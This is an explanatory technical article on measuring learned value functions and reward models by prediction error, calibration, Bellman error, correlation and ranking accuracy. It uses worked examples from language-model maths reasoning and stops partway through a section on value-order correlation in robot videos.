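# Measuring a learned value function: prediction error, correlation and pairwise ranking accuracy

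## What learned value functions are and how they are checked

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through rewards, a value function gives the total reward the program can expect from a given situation onward. In a board game, this is roughly the chance of winning from the current position. *Policy Evaluation with Temporal Differences* (Dann, Neumann and Peters, 2014) mentions value functions for failure probabilities in telecommunication networks, taxiing times at large airports and positions in Go. Nobody can tabulate exact values for problems of that size, so a trained function, today usually a neural network, estimates them. A reward model is a related trained function that scores a finished piece of work in place of a human judge. Both output a number, which anyone relying on it needs a way to check.

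### States, policies and values

A language model might work out step by step how many positive divisors 360 has. The quick method is to write 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the steps in between.

The state $s_t$ is the text before step $t$: the problem and the solution so far. The action $a_t$ is the next step. (Many papers treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action; the definitions stay the same.) A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy in exactly this sense, since it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The return is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, here the end of the solution:

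$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), a study of value estimates in language model training, sets it to 1. With a single reward at the end, every return is then either 1 or 0.

Three functions follow from the return:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

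$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state when the policy $\pi$ writes all the remaining steps. $Q$ is the expected return when the next step is $a$ and $\pi$ writes the rest. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better the step $a$ is than the policy's average in that state.

In the maths example, the return is 1 if the model reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The expected value of such a return is the probability that it is 1, so $V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the right answer from $s$. Pang and Wang (2026) point out in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that adding a step to a text leads to exactly one new text, so $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ and the advantage of a step is the change it makes to the probability of success.

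Suppose the model starts with the prime factorisation in 25% of attempts and solves the problem in 80% of those. In the other 75%, it starts listing divisors one by one and solves the problem in 40% of those. The value of the starting state is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, so factorising has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and listing has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

In one failed solution, the model factorises correctly (value 0.8), forgets to add 1 to the exponents and multiplies 3 × 2 × 1 (value 0.1), then answers 6 (reward 0). The advantages of the three steps are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.1. They add up to −0.5, which is the final reward minus the starting value of 0.5. This equality holds for every solution, and Pang and Wang use it. The large drop in value at the second step shows where the solution went wrong, which the final reward alone does not show.

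### How a critic learns

A critic is a learned value function that serves in the training of a policy. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the critic is a second network beside the policy. For language models it is often a copy of the starting model, with an output layer that produces one number in place of the layer that predicts words. The policy writes many solutions, and training adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to shrink the squared gap between its prediction in each state and the return that followed. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the loss for a solution of $T$ steps as

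$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\right)^2\right]$$

An individual target in this loss can be far from the state's true value. In the failed solution above, every state has the target 0, including the state just after the correct factorisation. But if 100 solutions pass through that state and 80 of them succeed, the prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average of their targets, 0.8. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* call the observed return an unbiased target, because the true value is by definition its expectation.

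The price is noise. Chance events pile up over a long episode, and Dann and colleagues note that the variance of the return often grows with its length. The usual remedy is bootstrapping, in which the critic's own estimate for the next state stands in for the rest of the episode. The target becomes $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$. This rests on the Bellman equation, which the true values satisfy:

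$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s]$$

A bootstrapped target includes randomness from only one step, but it is biased because it also includes the critic's error in estimating the value of the next state. The slides illustrate this tradeoff with a random walk over 1,000 positions. In that example, bootstrapped values end up farther from the true values than values learned from full returns do, though their relative sizes stay fairly accurate.

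### How a reward model learns

Checking the final answer works for the divisor problem, but it cannot distinguish a solution that explains the rule from one that only states it when both end in 24. A request for advice or a poem has no answer key. Reward models can score outputs in both cases. Annotators read a prompt $x$ with two outputs and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns from many such choices to assign a score $r(x,y)$ to any output $y$.

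The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each output's score plus a random error and picks the output with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly this formula. An output has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

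Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen output and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen output leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

Only differences between scores enter this loss, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would also fit the data equally well. Until someone fixes a zero point, a reward of 2.3 cannot be true or false in the way a critic's prediction of 0.8 can. Zeng and colleagues show that knowing the reward of one reference output is enough to make the solution unique. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model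 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that outputs of the starting policy average 0.

### A value function belongs to one policy

If a weaker language model takes over the divisor problem just after the correct factorisation and finishes it correctly only 30% of the time, the value of the same text is 0.3 instead of 0.8. Both values are correct, each for its own policy, and the superscript in $V^\pi$ specifies the policy. A reward model needs no superscript because it gives a text the same score no matter who wrote it.

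Training changes the policy, so the critic has to be trained alongside it to stay accurate. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including information about the policy in the critic's prompt, namely the size of the model attempting the problem and a running average of that model's rewards. The critic is itself a language model, which reasons in words before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10.

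Outcome reward models and value functions overlap more than these definitions suggest. An outcome reward model predicts, at each token of a solution, whether the final answer will be correct, and it can have the same architecture as a critic. If all its training solutions come from a single policy, its best prediction at each token is that policy's success rate from that point, which is $V^\pi$. Lambert distinguishes the two by how they are trained, with the outcome reward model learning from a fixed set of labelled solutions and the value function from fresh samples of the current policy.

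### Where the ground truth comes from

The direct way to check a value function's prediction is to compare it with the average outcome of many attempts from the same point. This is unusually easy with a language model, because it can continue the same unfinished solution any number of times, whereas a robot usually can't be returned to the exact state it was in partway through a movement. Kazemnejad and colleagues sample 256 continuations from each reasoning step and take the share that end correctly, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.03. Shan and colleagues also average over several continuations of partial solutions.

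The reference for a whole policy is the return it earns when it is run. This requires only one number per policy, the expected return from the environment's starting states, whereas *VinePPO* needs a true value for every state it tests. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gets this number by running every candidate in the real environment. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs every policy from the same large set of starting states and averages each policy's returns, so that no policy is favoured by a lucky draw of starting states. These returns are easy to get in a simulator, but in a hospital or a factory, running the policies may be what the predictions were meant to avoid.

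Researchers usually check reward models against human preference labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes the traditional test, which takes a fixed set of output pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected output, and counts how often the reward model scores the chosen output higher. This test closely resembles the task the model was trained on, but is less like the task it is later used for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a learned reward is used to train an agent, not to compare pieces of behaviour directly, and warns that this mismatch may produce inferior policies.

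Human labels are also expensive, and a study of what happens during training needs new ones at every stage. Gao and colleagues therefore use a larger reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labels 100,000 pairs of outputs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, train on 90% of these labels, and the rest are the test set. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and learners of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

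The arrangement gives every output a true score, at any point in training and with little effort. However, it measures agreement with another model. If the gold model and the smaller ones share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, the experiment cannot reveal it.

### Four uses and three metrics

Errors in these functions matter through what people do with the predictions. Four uses cover most of the practice:

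- To choose an action, a program compares the predicted values of several candidates, such as possible next steps in a solution, and takes the highest.
- In training, a critic supplies either the baseline that turns a return into an advantage or the bootstrapped target that replaces the unseen part of the return.
- To choose between finished policies, as *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) describes, one predicts the value of each and keeps the policy with the largest prediction.
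- A reward model can itself become the reward, which a policy then maximises through reinforcement learning or through best-of-n, that is, by sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

Three kinds of metric measure how good the predictions are. Value-prediction error is the typical distance between a prediction and the true value. Correlation is how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true values, regardless of level or scale. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the predictions order correctly.

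The choice between prediction error, correlation and pairwise ranking accuracy depends on the ground truth. Any of the three can be used with averaged continuations, returns from actual runs or gold scores, because these are all numbers, though scores without a natural zero or unit must first be put on a common scale. A human preference label shows which output is preferred but not by how much, so a reward model checked only against such labels can be measured by its pairwise ranking accuracy but not by its distance from the truth.

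## Value-prediction error

When the ground truth is a number, one can subtract it from the prediction and average the size of the differences. For $N$ test states with predictions $\hat V(s_i)$ and ground-truth values $V(s_i)$, the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\hat V(s_i) - V(s_i)\right)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|\hat V(s_i) - V(s_i)\right|$$

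A third measure, tolerance accuracy, is the share of predictions that lie within a chosen distance of the truth.

In the failed divisor solution, the true values were 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the correct factorisation and 0.1 after the mistake. Suppose a critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. Its errors are 0, −0.2 and +0.3, so its MAE is 0.17 and its MSE is 0.043. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the error of +0.3 contributes 69% of the MSE but only 60% of the MAE. With a tolerance of 0.05, only the first prediction counts as correct, so the accuracy is one in three, and doubling the other two errors would not change it.

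Kazemnejad and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it is within 0.05 of the ground truth. On competition maths problems, the accuracy of their PPO critic rose gradually to 65% during training. Their method replaces the critic with the average of nine fresh continuations per state, and reached 70–90%. This average is always a multiple of 1/9. When the ground truth is 0.5, the prediction is always counted as wrong, because the nearest multiples, 0.44 and 0.56, are both outside the tolerance. The method's high accuracy suggests that most of the tested states had values near 0 or 1, where nine samples usually agree.

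### The choice of test states

All three measures are averages over states, so they depend on how much each state counts. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) write the weights into the formula:

$$\text{MSVE} = \sum_s d(s)\left[V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s)\right]^2$$

Here $d(s)$ is the fraction of time steps that the policy spends in state $s$. Other weights can change which critic has the lowest error. For example, critic A might be off by 0.05 early in a solution and 0.25 late in it, while critic B is off by 0.15 everywhere.

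| Share of early states in the test | MAE of A | MAE of B | MSE of A | MSE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.0145 | 0.0225 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0325 | 0.0225 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.0505 | 0.0225 |

Real critics can have the profile of critic A. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's error grew as a solution progressed, while the error of the sampled averages shrank. They suspect that memorization helps the critic on early steps, which closely resemble the training data, but not on later steps, which are too varied.

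Averaging the error over all tokens also gives a solution of 4,000 tokens ten times the weight of one with 400. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 evenly spaced positions in each of 64 solutions and splits the MSE into two parts. The first is the squared error of each solution's average prediction. The second is the squared error that remains after subtracting the solution's average prediction from each prediction and its average true value from each true value. In the divisor solution, a critic that predicts 0.47 in all three states gets the average right but misses the changes between steps, so its MSE of 0.082 comes entirely from the second part. A critic that follows every rise and fall but is always 0.2 too high has an MSE of 0.04, all from the first part.

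### Noise in single returns

Sampling many continuations from every test state is expensive. A cheaper check scores the critic against the one return that followed each state, as the training loss does. That return can be written as $G = V(s) + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the luck of the particular attempt and averages zero in every state. Then

$$(\hat V - G)^2 = (\hat V - V)^2 - 2(\hat V - V)\,\eta + \eta^2$$

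The middle term averages to zero, as long as the critic has not trained on the returns in the test. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat V - G)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat V - V)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid s)\right]$$

The last term is a noise floor that no predictor can get below on fresh data. At the start of the divisor problem, the true value is 0.5 and each return is 0 or 1. A perfect prediction of 0.5 misses every return by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25. A prediction of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36 after a failure and 0.16 after a success, or 0.26 on average. Being off from the true value by 0.1 raises the mean squared error by only 0.01.

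A difference this small is hard to detect. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) simulates medical predictions with known true risks. In one setting with 300 patients, exact predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168, and predictions that were 0.1 too high had a median of 0.178. The middle 95% of scores ran from 0.145 to 0.191 for the exact predictions and from 0.161 to 0.196 for the biased ones.

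The floor also affects how to read a training curve. *Le Critique* (2026), a study of critics for language models, trains its value models on single returns, so even a perfect model would have a large loss. A loss near zero would suggest that the model had memorised its data.

When MAE is measured against single returns, it can favor a wrong prediction. If returns are either 0 or 1 and the true value is 0.8, always predicting 0.8 gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while always predicting 1 gives 0.2. MAE therefore needs a ground truth averaged over many returns.

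### Noise in an averaged ground truth

Averaging $n$ independent continuations divides the noise by $n$. For a true success probability $p$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

This variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.031 for 8 samples and about 0.001 for 256. The measured MSE is the true MSE plus the average of this variance. If one critic has a true MSE of 0.02 and another has 0.01, eight-sample averages at $p = 0.5$ give 0.051 and 0.041. The gap is unchanged, but the second critic's error now appears about 20% lower instead of 50% lower. Anyone who knows the number of samples $n$ can correct for this by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from each state's squared error, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate. The correction works because the subtracted term equals the noise variance exactly on average.

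Sampling noise affects tolerance accuracy more. When predictions are compared with an eight-sample average, a perfect prediction of 0.5 counts as correct only if exactly four of the eight continuations succeed, which happens 27% of the time. With 256 samples, it counts as correct about 88% of the time.

Li and colleagues draw more samples for states where the estimate is noisier. They start with 128 continuations per state and add 64 at a time, up to 256, stopping once the 95% confidence interval extends no more than 0.04 to either side of the estimated success rate. Sampling can stop early for states with success rates near 0 or 1, while states near 0.5 get the full 256.

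*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of each of about 5,000 partial maths solutions from 20 continuations. A PPO critic had an MAE of 0.161 on problems it had not trained on. A baseline that gave every state of a problem the same value, the average reward of 40 solutions to that problem, had an MAE of 0.164. Part of both figures may be sampling noise, since even a perfect predictor would have an MAE of 0.088 in states with a true value of 0.5. But both methods face the same noise, and the critic's MAE is only 0.003 lower even though only the critic uses the steps in the partial solution.

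### Comparing errors across datasets

Suppose 5% of attempts succeed on a set of hard problems. A predictor that always outputs 0.05 has an MSE of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 against single outcomes. Against the true values, its MSE is the variance of those values, which is 0.0475 if every state leads to certain success or certain failure, and lower otherwise. On a dataset where half the attempts succeed, the best constant predictor has an MSE of 0.25 against single outcomes. An MSE of 0.05 would be a strong result on that dataset, but on the hard problems it would be slightly worse than always predicting 0.05.

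Process reward models score each step of a solution, and people often read these scores as the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares the scores of one such model with sampled success rates. For solutions written by the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, the MSE was 0.241 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 0.194 on the much harder AIME exams. Llama solves 22.6% of the MATH500 problems and 0.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, so constant predictions at those rates would have MSEs of at most about 0.175 and 0.004. Although the process reward model's MSE is lower on AIME, it is more than 40 times that of a constant prediction there, and only somewhat higher than that of a constant on MATH500.

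A common remedy is to divide the MSE by the MSE of the constant prediction and subtract the result from 1. For binary outcomes this is the scaled Brier score. Explained variance is closely related but ignores a constant offset in the predictions. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) finds the scaled Brier score useful for comparing conditions with different base rates, but less so for comparing methods within one condition. In that paper, the scaled and raw scores favoured opposite methods when samples were very small and events were rare.

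### Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the MSE between predicted probabilities and binary outcomes. Park and colleagues and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also use the name for the MSE between predicted probabilities and success rates averaged over many continuations. A perfect predictor at $p = 0.5$ scores 0.25 under the first definition and close to 0 under the second, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which ground truth was used.

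Both papers also report a "positive" Brier score, which includes only overestimates. Overestimates account for nearly all of the squared error in the MATH500 example above (0.223 out of 0.241).

A predictor is calibrated if attempts from the states it values at 0.7 succeed 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between the average prediction and the average success rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

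A perfectly calibrated critic can be less accurate than a miscalibrated one. After the first step of the divisor problem, 25% of attempts are in a state with value 0.8 and 75% are in one with value 0.4. A critic that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all attempts succeed, but its MSE against the true values is 0.03. A critic that predicts 0.9 and 0.5 for the two states has a calibration error of 0.1 but an MSE of 0.01. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor that ignores its input and returns the overall average gets a perfect score on measures that use bins.

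Average calibration error, unlike ECE, gives every bin equal weight, however few predictions the bin holds. Park and colleagues retrained the output layer of the process reward model, which reduced its ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on the AIME problems from 0.236 to 0.004 and its average calibration error from 0.492 to 0.131. Most predictions were now close to the truth, but some bins with few predictions were still far off.

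### Bellman error is a different quantity

Outside language models, true values are often unavailable. A quantity that needs only recorded data is the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target. Temporal-difference learning trains value functions on this gap, and *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) calls it the most widely used method for learning them. The expected gap is the Bellman error:

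$$\epsilon(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')\right]$$

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compare it with the value error $\Delta(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so subtracting them from both sides leaves

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',a')\right]$$

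Errors with the same sign in successive states therefore cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value function that is 1 too high in every state has a Bellman error of 0.01. One that is 1 too high or 1 too low at random in each state has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its predictions are just as far from the true values. A constant offset would have to reach 100 to produce the same Bellman error. With $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models, a constant offset cancels completely at every step except the last, where the target is the reward alone.

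Missing data causes a second problem. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action the policy can reach, the values are correct, but a finite dataset rarely covers them all. In a toy example from Fujimoto and colleagues, every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the data contain a single transition from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$. If the value function assigns 100 to $s_0$ and 100/γ to $s_1$, the Bellman error on the data is exactly zero, but the value error at $s_0$ is 100. Any other number in place of 100 also gives zero Bellman error, so infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data.

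The same paper tests this on simulated robots with two training methods. Bellman residual minimisation reduces the Bellman error directly, adjusting both the prediction and the next-state estimate inside the target. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed while it adjusts the prediction, then updates the target and repeats. With a million transitions from the policy under evaluation, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman errors and usually the highest value errors. The contrast was sharper when a noisier policy had collected the data. On a simulated humanoid at the highest noise level, residual minimisation had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and an average value error of 63% of the typical true value, compared with 484 and 10% for fitted Q-evaluation.

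Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error still correlates strongly with value error among functions trained by the same algorithm, when the test data come from the policy under evaluation. Researchers disagree about whether it can help choose between policies. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) identifies conditions under which it can, and reports good results on Atari games with a more accurate estimate of the Bellman error. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) concludes that the conditions are generally stricter than those for estimating each policy's return, but that a method based on Bellman errors has the practical advantage of being easy to tune.

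### When the level itself matters

Choosing the best of several candidates only requires ranking them correctly. As Park and colleagues note, best-of-n would still choose the same output if the predictor applied any increasing function to the true success probabilities. The predicted values themselves matter when a program compares them with a number from elsewhere, such as a threshold below which it gives up on a solution or answers "I don't know".

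Deciding how many solutions to sample is one such case. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Reaching at least one success with probability $C$ therefore takes

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For $C = 0.99$, that is 7 attempts at $p = 0.5$ and 90 at $p = 0.05$. A predictor that reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.05 stops after 7 attempts, which have only a 30% chance of including a correct answer.

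Park and colleagues tested this rule on MATH500 with a maximum of 64 attempts. Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.6% of the problems with one attempt and 47.6% with best-of-64. With the original, overconfident scores, the rule allowed about one attempt per problem and accuracy was 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, it allowed an average of 41 attempts and accuracy was 46.2%. The original process reward model picked the final answer in both cases, so ranking ability cannot explain the difference. However, some of the gain may come from the deliberately low estimates of success probability used in the recalibrated version.

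Predicted values may also need to be weighed against costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, a large model succeeds 90% of the time at 15 cents per call, and a small one succeeds 80% of the time at 1 cent. The small model is the better choice because its expected net value is 79 cents, compared with 75 for the large one. A predictor that gives success rates of 0.95 for the large model and 0.60 for the small one ranks them correctly by success rate, but it exaggerates the gap so much that the large model looks like the better choice.

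In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for this kind of decision. It uses a prompt and 256 of a language model's past results to estimate how often the model will succeed on that prompt, before the model has written anything. Training the predictor only to rank prompts would leave the overall level of its estimates undetermined, as with reward models, so they give 75% of the weight to a second loss that penalises wrong probabilities.

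A forecast made before deployment also has to be accurate in absolute terms, because it may be used to decide whether a system is good enough to use at all. On prompts absent from its training data, V0 had an MSE of 0.138 to 0.165 for three language models, measured against the average of ten attempts. Conventional value models, trained alongside each language model, had MSEs of 0.267, 0.474 and 0.583. All three are worse than predicting 0.5 for every prompt, which gives an MSE of at most 0.25.

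## Correlation and explained variance

A constant offset raises a critic's MSE but doesn't affect a program that only compares states. It doesn't change correlation either, which measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true values. Explained variance is also unaffected by the offset, but it drops when predictions vary too much or too little.

### Four measures on five states

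Suppose a critic estimates the values of five unfinished solutions.

| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Prediction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The critic puts only C and D in the wrong order. Pearson's r measures how close the points come to a rising straight line. With bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat V_i - \bar{\hat V})(V_i - \bar V)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat V_i - \bar{\hat V})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (V_i - \bar V)^2}}$$

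The averages are 0.6 and 0.5. The numerator is 0.30, and the two sums of squares are 0.30 and 0.40, so r = 0.30/√0.12 = 0.87.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of values. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and true rank of state $i$. C and D are each one rank off, so rho = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

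Kendall's tau counts pairs of states. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite order from the number in the same order and divides by the number of all pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so tau = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The same swap lowers rho by 0.1 and tau by 0.2, so a tau of 0.8 in one paper is not necessarily worse than a rho of 0.9 in another.

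Explained variance compares the variance of the errors with the variance of the true values:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V - \hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)}$$

The five prediction errors (predicted minus true value) are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Their variance is 0.02 and the variance of the true values is 0.08, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. A critic scores 1 if its predictions are perfect or all off by the same amount. It scores 0 if it predicts the same number everywhere, and below 0 if its errors vary more than the true values.

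### What each measure ignores

| Change to all predictions | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Any increasing transformation | changes | unchanged | unchanged | changes |

Halving the five predictions leaves all three correlations as they were but lowers the explained variance from 0.75 to 0.56. Doubling them lowers it to 0. If $k$ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, then

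$$\text{EV} = r^2 - (r-k)^2$$

Explained variance therefore never exceeds r², and equals it only when k = r, which holds for the example critic. Squaring the critic's predictions keeps their order, so rho and tau stay the same, but r falls to 0.85 and the explained variance to 0.71.

Ranking predictions correctly matters most when they are used only to decide where to direct effort. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. A predictor therefore estimates the chance of success beforehand, and the program gives more attempts to problems likely to produce both outcomes. In maths training with an 8-billion-parameter model, 60.6% of problems produced both outcomes, compared with 26.8% when the program chose problems at random and gave each the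 same number of attempts.

Zou and colleagues score this predictor with Spearman's rho because they consider relative order more important than calibration for dividing a budget. A bad prediction wastes attempts, but the training update never uses the predicted values.

Even here, order is not quite enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability $v$, the chance that $m$ attempts include both outcomes is

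$$1 - v^m - (1-v)^m$$

This is highest at $v = 0.5$. With two attempts, it is 0.50 for a problem with a success rate of 0.5 and 0.42 for one with a rate of 0.7. A predictor that outputs the squares of these rates, 0.25 and 0.49, has a perfect rho, but the same calculation on its predictions gives 0.375 and 0.50, so the program would favour the wrong problem. Zou and colleagues train their predictor on squared error, which pushes its outputs toward the actual success rates.

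### Pooled and within-state correlation

TRACE chooses between problems, so correlation across problems is a suitable test of its first stage. A critic that picks the best next step in a solution must correctly rank steps that start from the same state. A pooled correlation mixes all states, so it can be high even if the critic cannot rank those steps at all.

Suppose two critics each score three possible next steps in an easy problem and three in a hard one.

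| | Steps in the easy problem | Steps in the hard problem | Pooled r | r within each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | | |
| Critic X | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.96 | counted as 0 |
| Critic Y | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.95 | −1 |

Critic X predicts a higher value for the easier problem but the same value for every step within a problem. Its correlation within each problem is therefore undefined, because the formula divides by zero, though such cases are usually counted as 0. Critic Y gives its highest value to the worst step in both problems, yet its pooled correlation is almost as high as X's. Pooled explained variance is also high, at 0.93 for X and 0.90 for Y, so it does not reveal these failures either.

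The reason is that most of the variance in the true values lies between the problems:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\bar V_x)}_{\text{between problems}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(V \mid x)\right]}_{\text{within problems}}$$

Here $\bar V_x$ is the average true value in problem $x$. The first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.0067, so a critic that outputs only the average for each of the two problems explains 93% of the variance. A pooled score is informative only when compared with that critic's score. Chen and colleagues used this kind of baseline for MAE.

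Pooled correlation can also be low when the correlation within each problem is perfect. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if a constant is added to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt, so that constant can differ between prompts. If a model scores all six steps perfectly but adds 1 to every score in the hard problem, its correlation within each problem is 1 and its pooled correlation is −0.79. Correlation within prompts is therefore safer for reward models, but it needs many prompts because a random order of three outputs is completely right one time in six.

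### The range and noise of the test set

Correlation also depends on how varied the test states are. If a critic's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and are unrelated to the true values, whose standard deviation is $\sigma_V$, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_e^2}}, \qquad \text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_V^2}$$

| Test set | $\sigma_V$ | $\sigma_e$ | MSE | Pearson's r | Explained variance |
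|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Narrow | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.45 | −3 |

The critic is equally accurate on both sets, but on the narrow set its errors are larger than the differences between the states' values, so it would be unreliable for choosing among those states. The low correlation correctly reflects this problem, not a loss of accuracy. Two critics' correlations are comparable only if they are computed on the same test states.

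Noisy targets also lower both measures. After the first step of the divisor problem, the true values have a variance of 0.03, while single returns have a variance of 0.25. Even a perfect critic therefore has an explained variance of only 0.03/0.25 = 0.12 and a correlation of 0.35 when measured against single returns.

### Value-order correlation in robot videos

Some robot models estimate from video how much of a task is complete. The true value of each frame is rarely available, so researchers often use time instead. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in a video of an expert completing the task. They wanted a test that was practical for hundreds of tasks, because training a policy for each would take a lot of resources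 and earlier researchers had mostly judged the value curves by eye.

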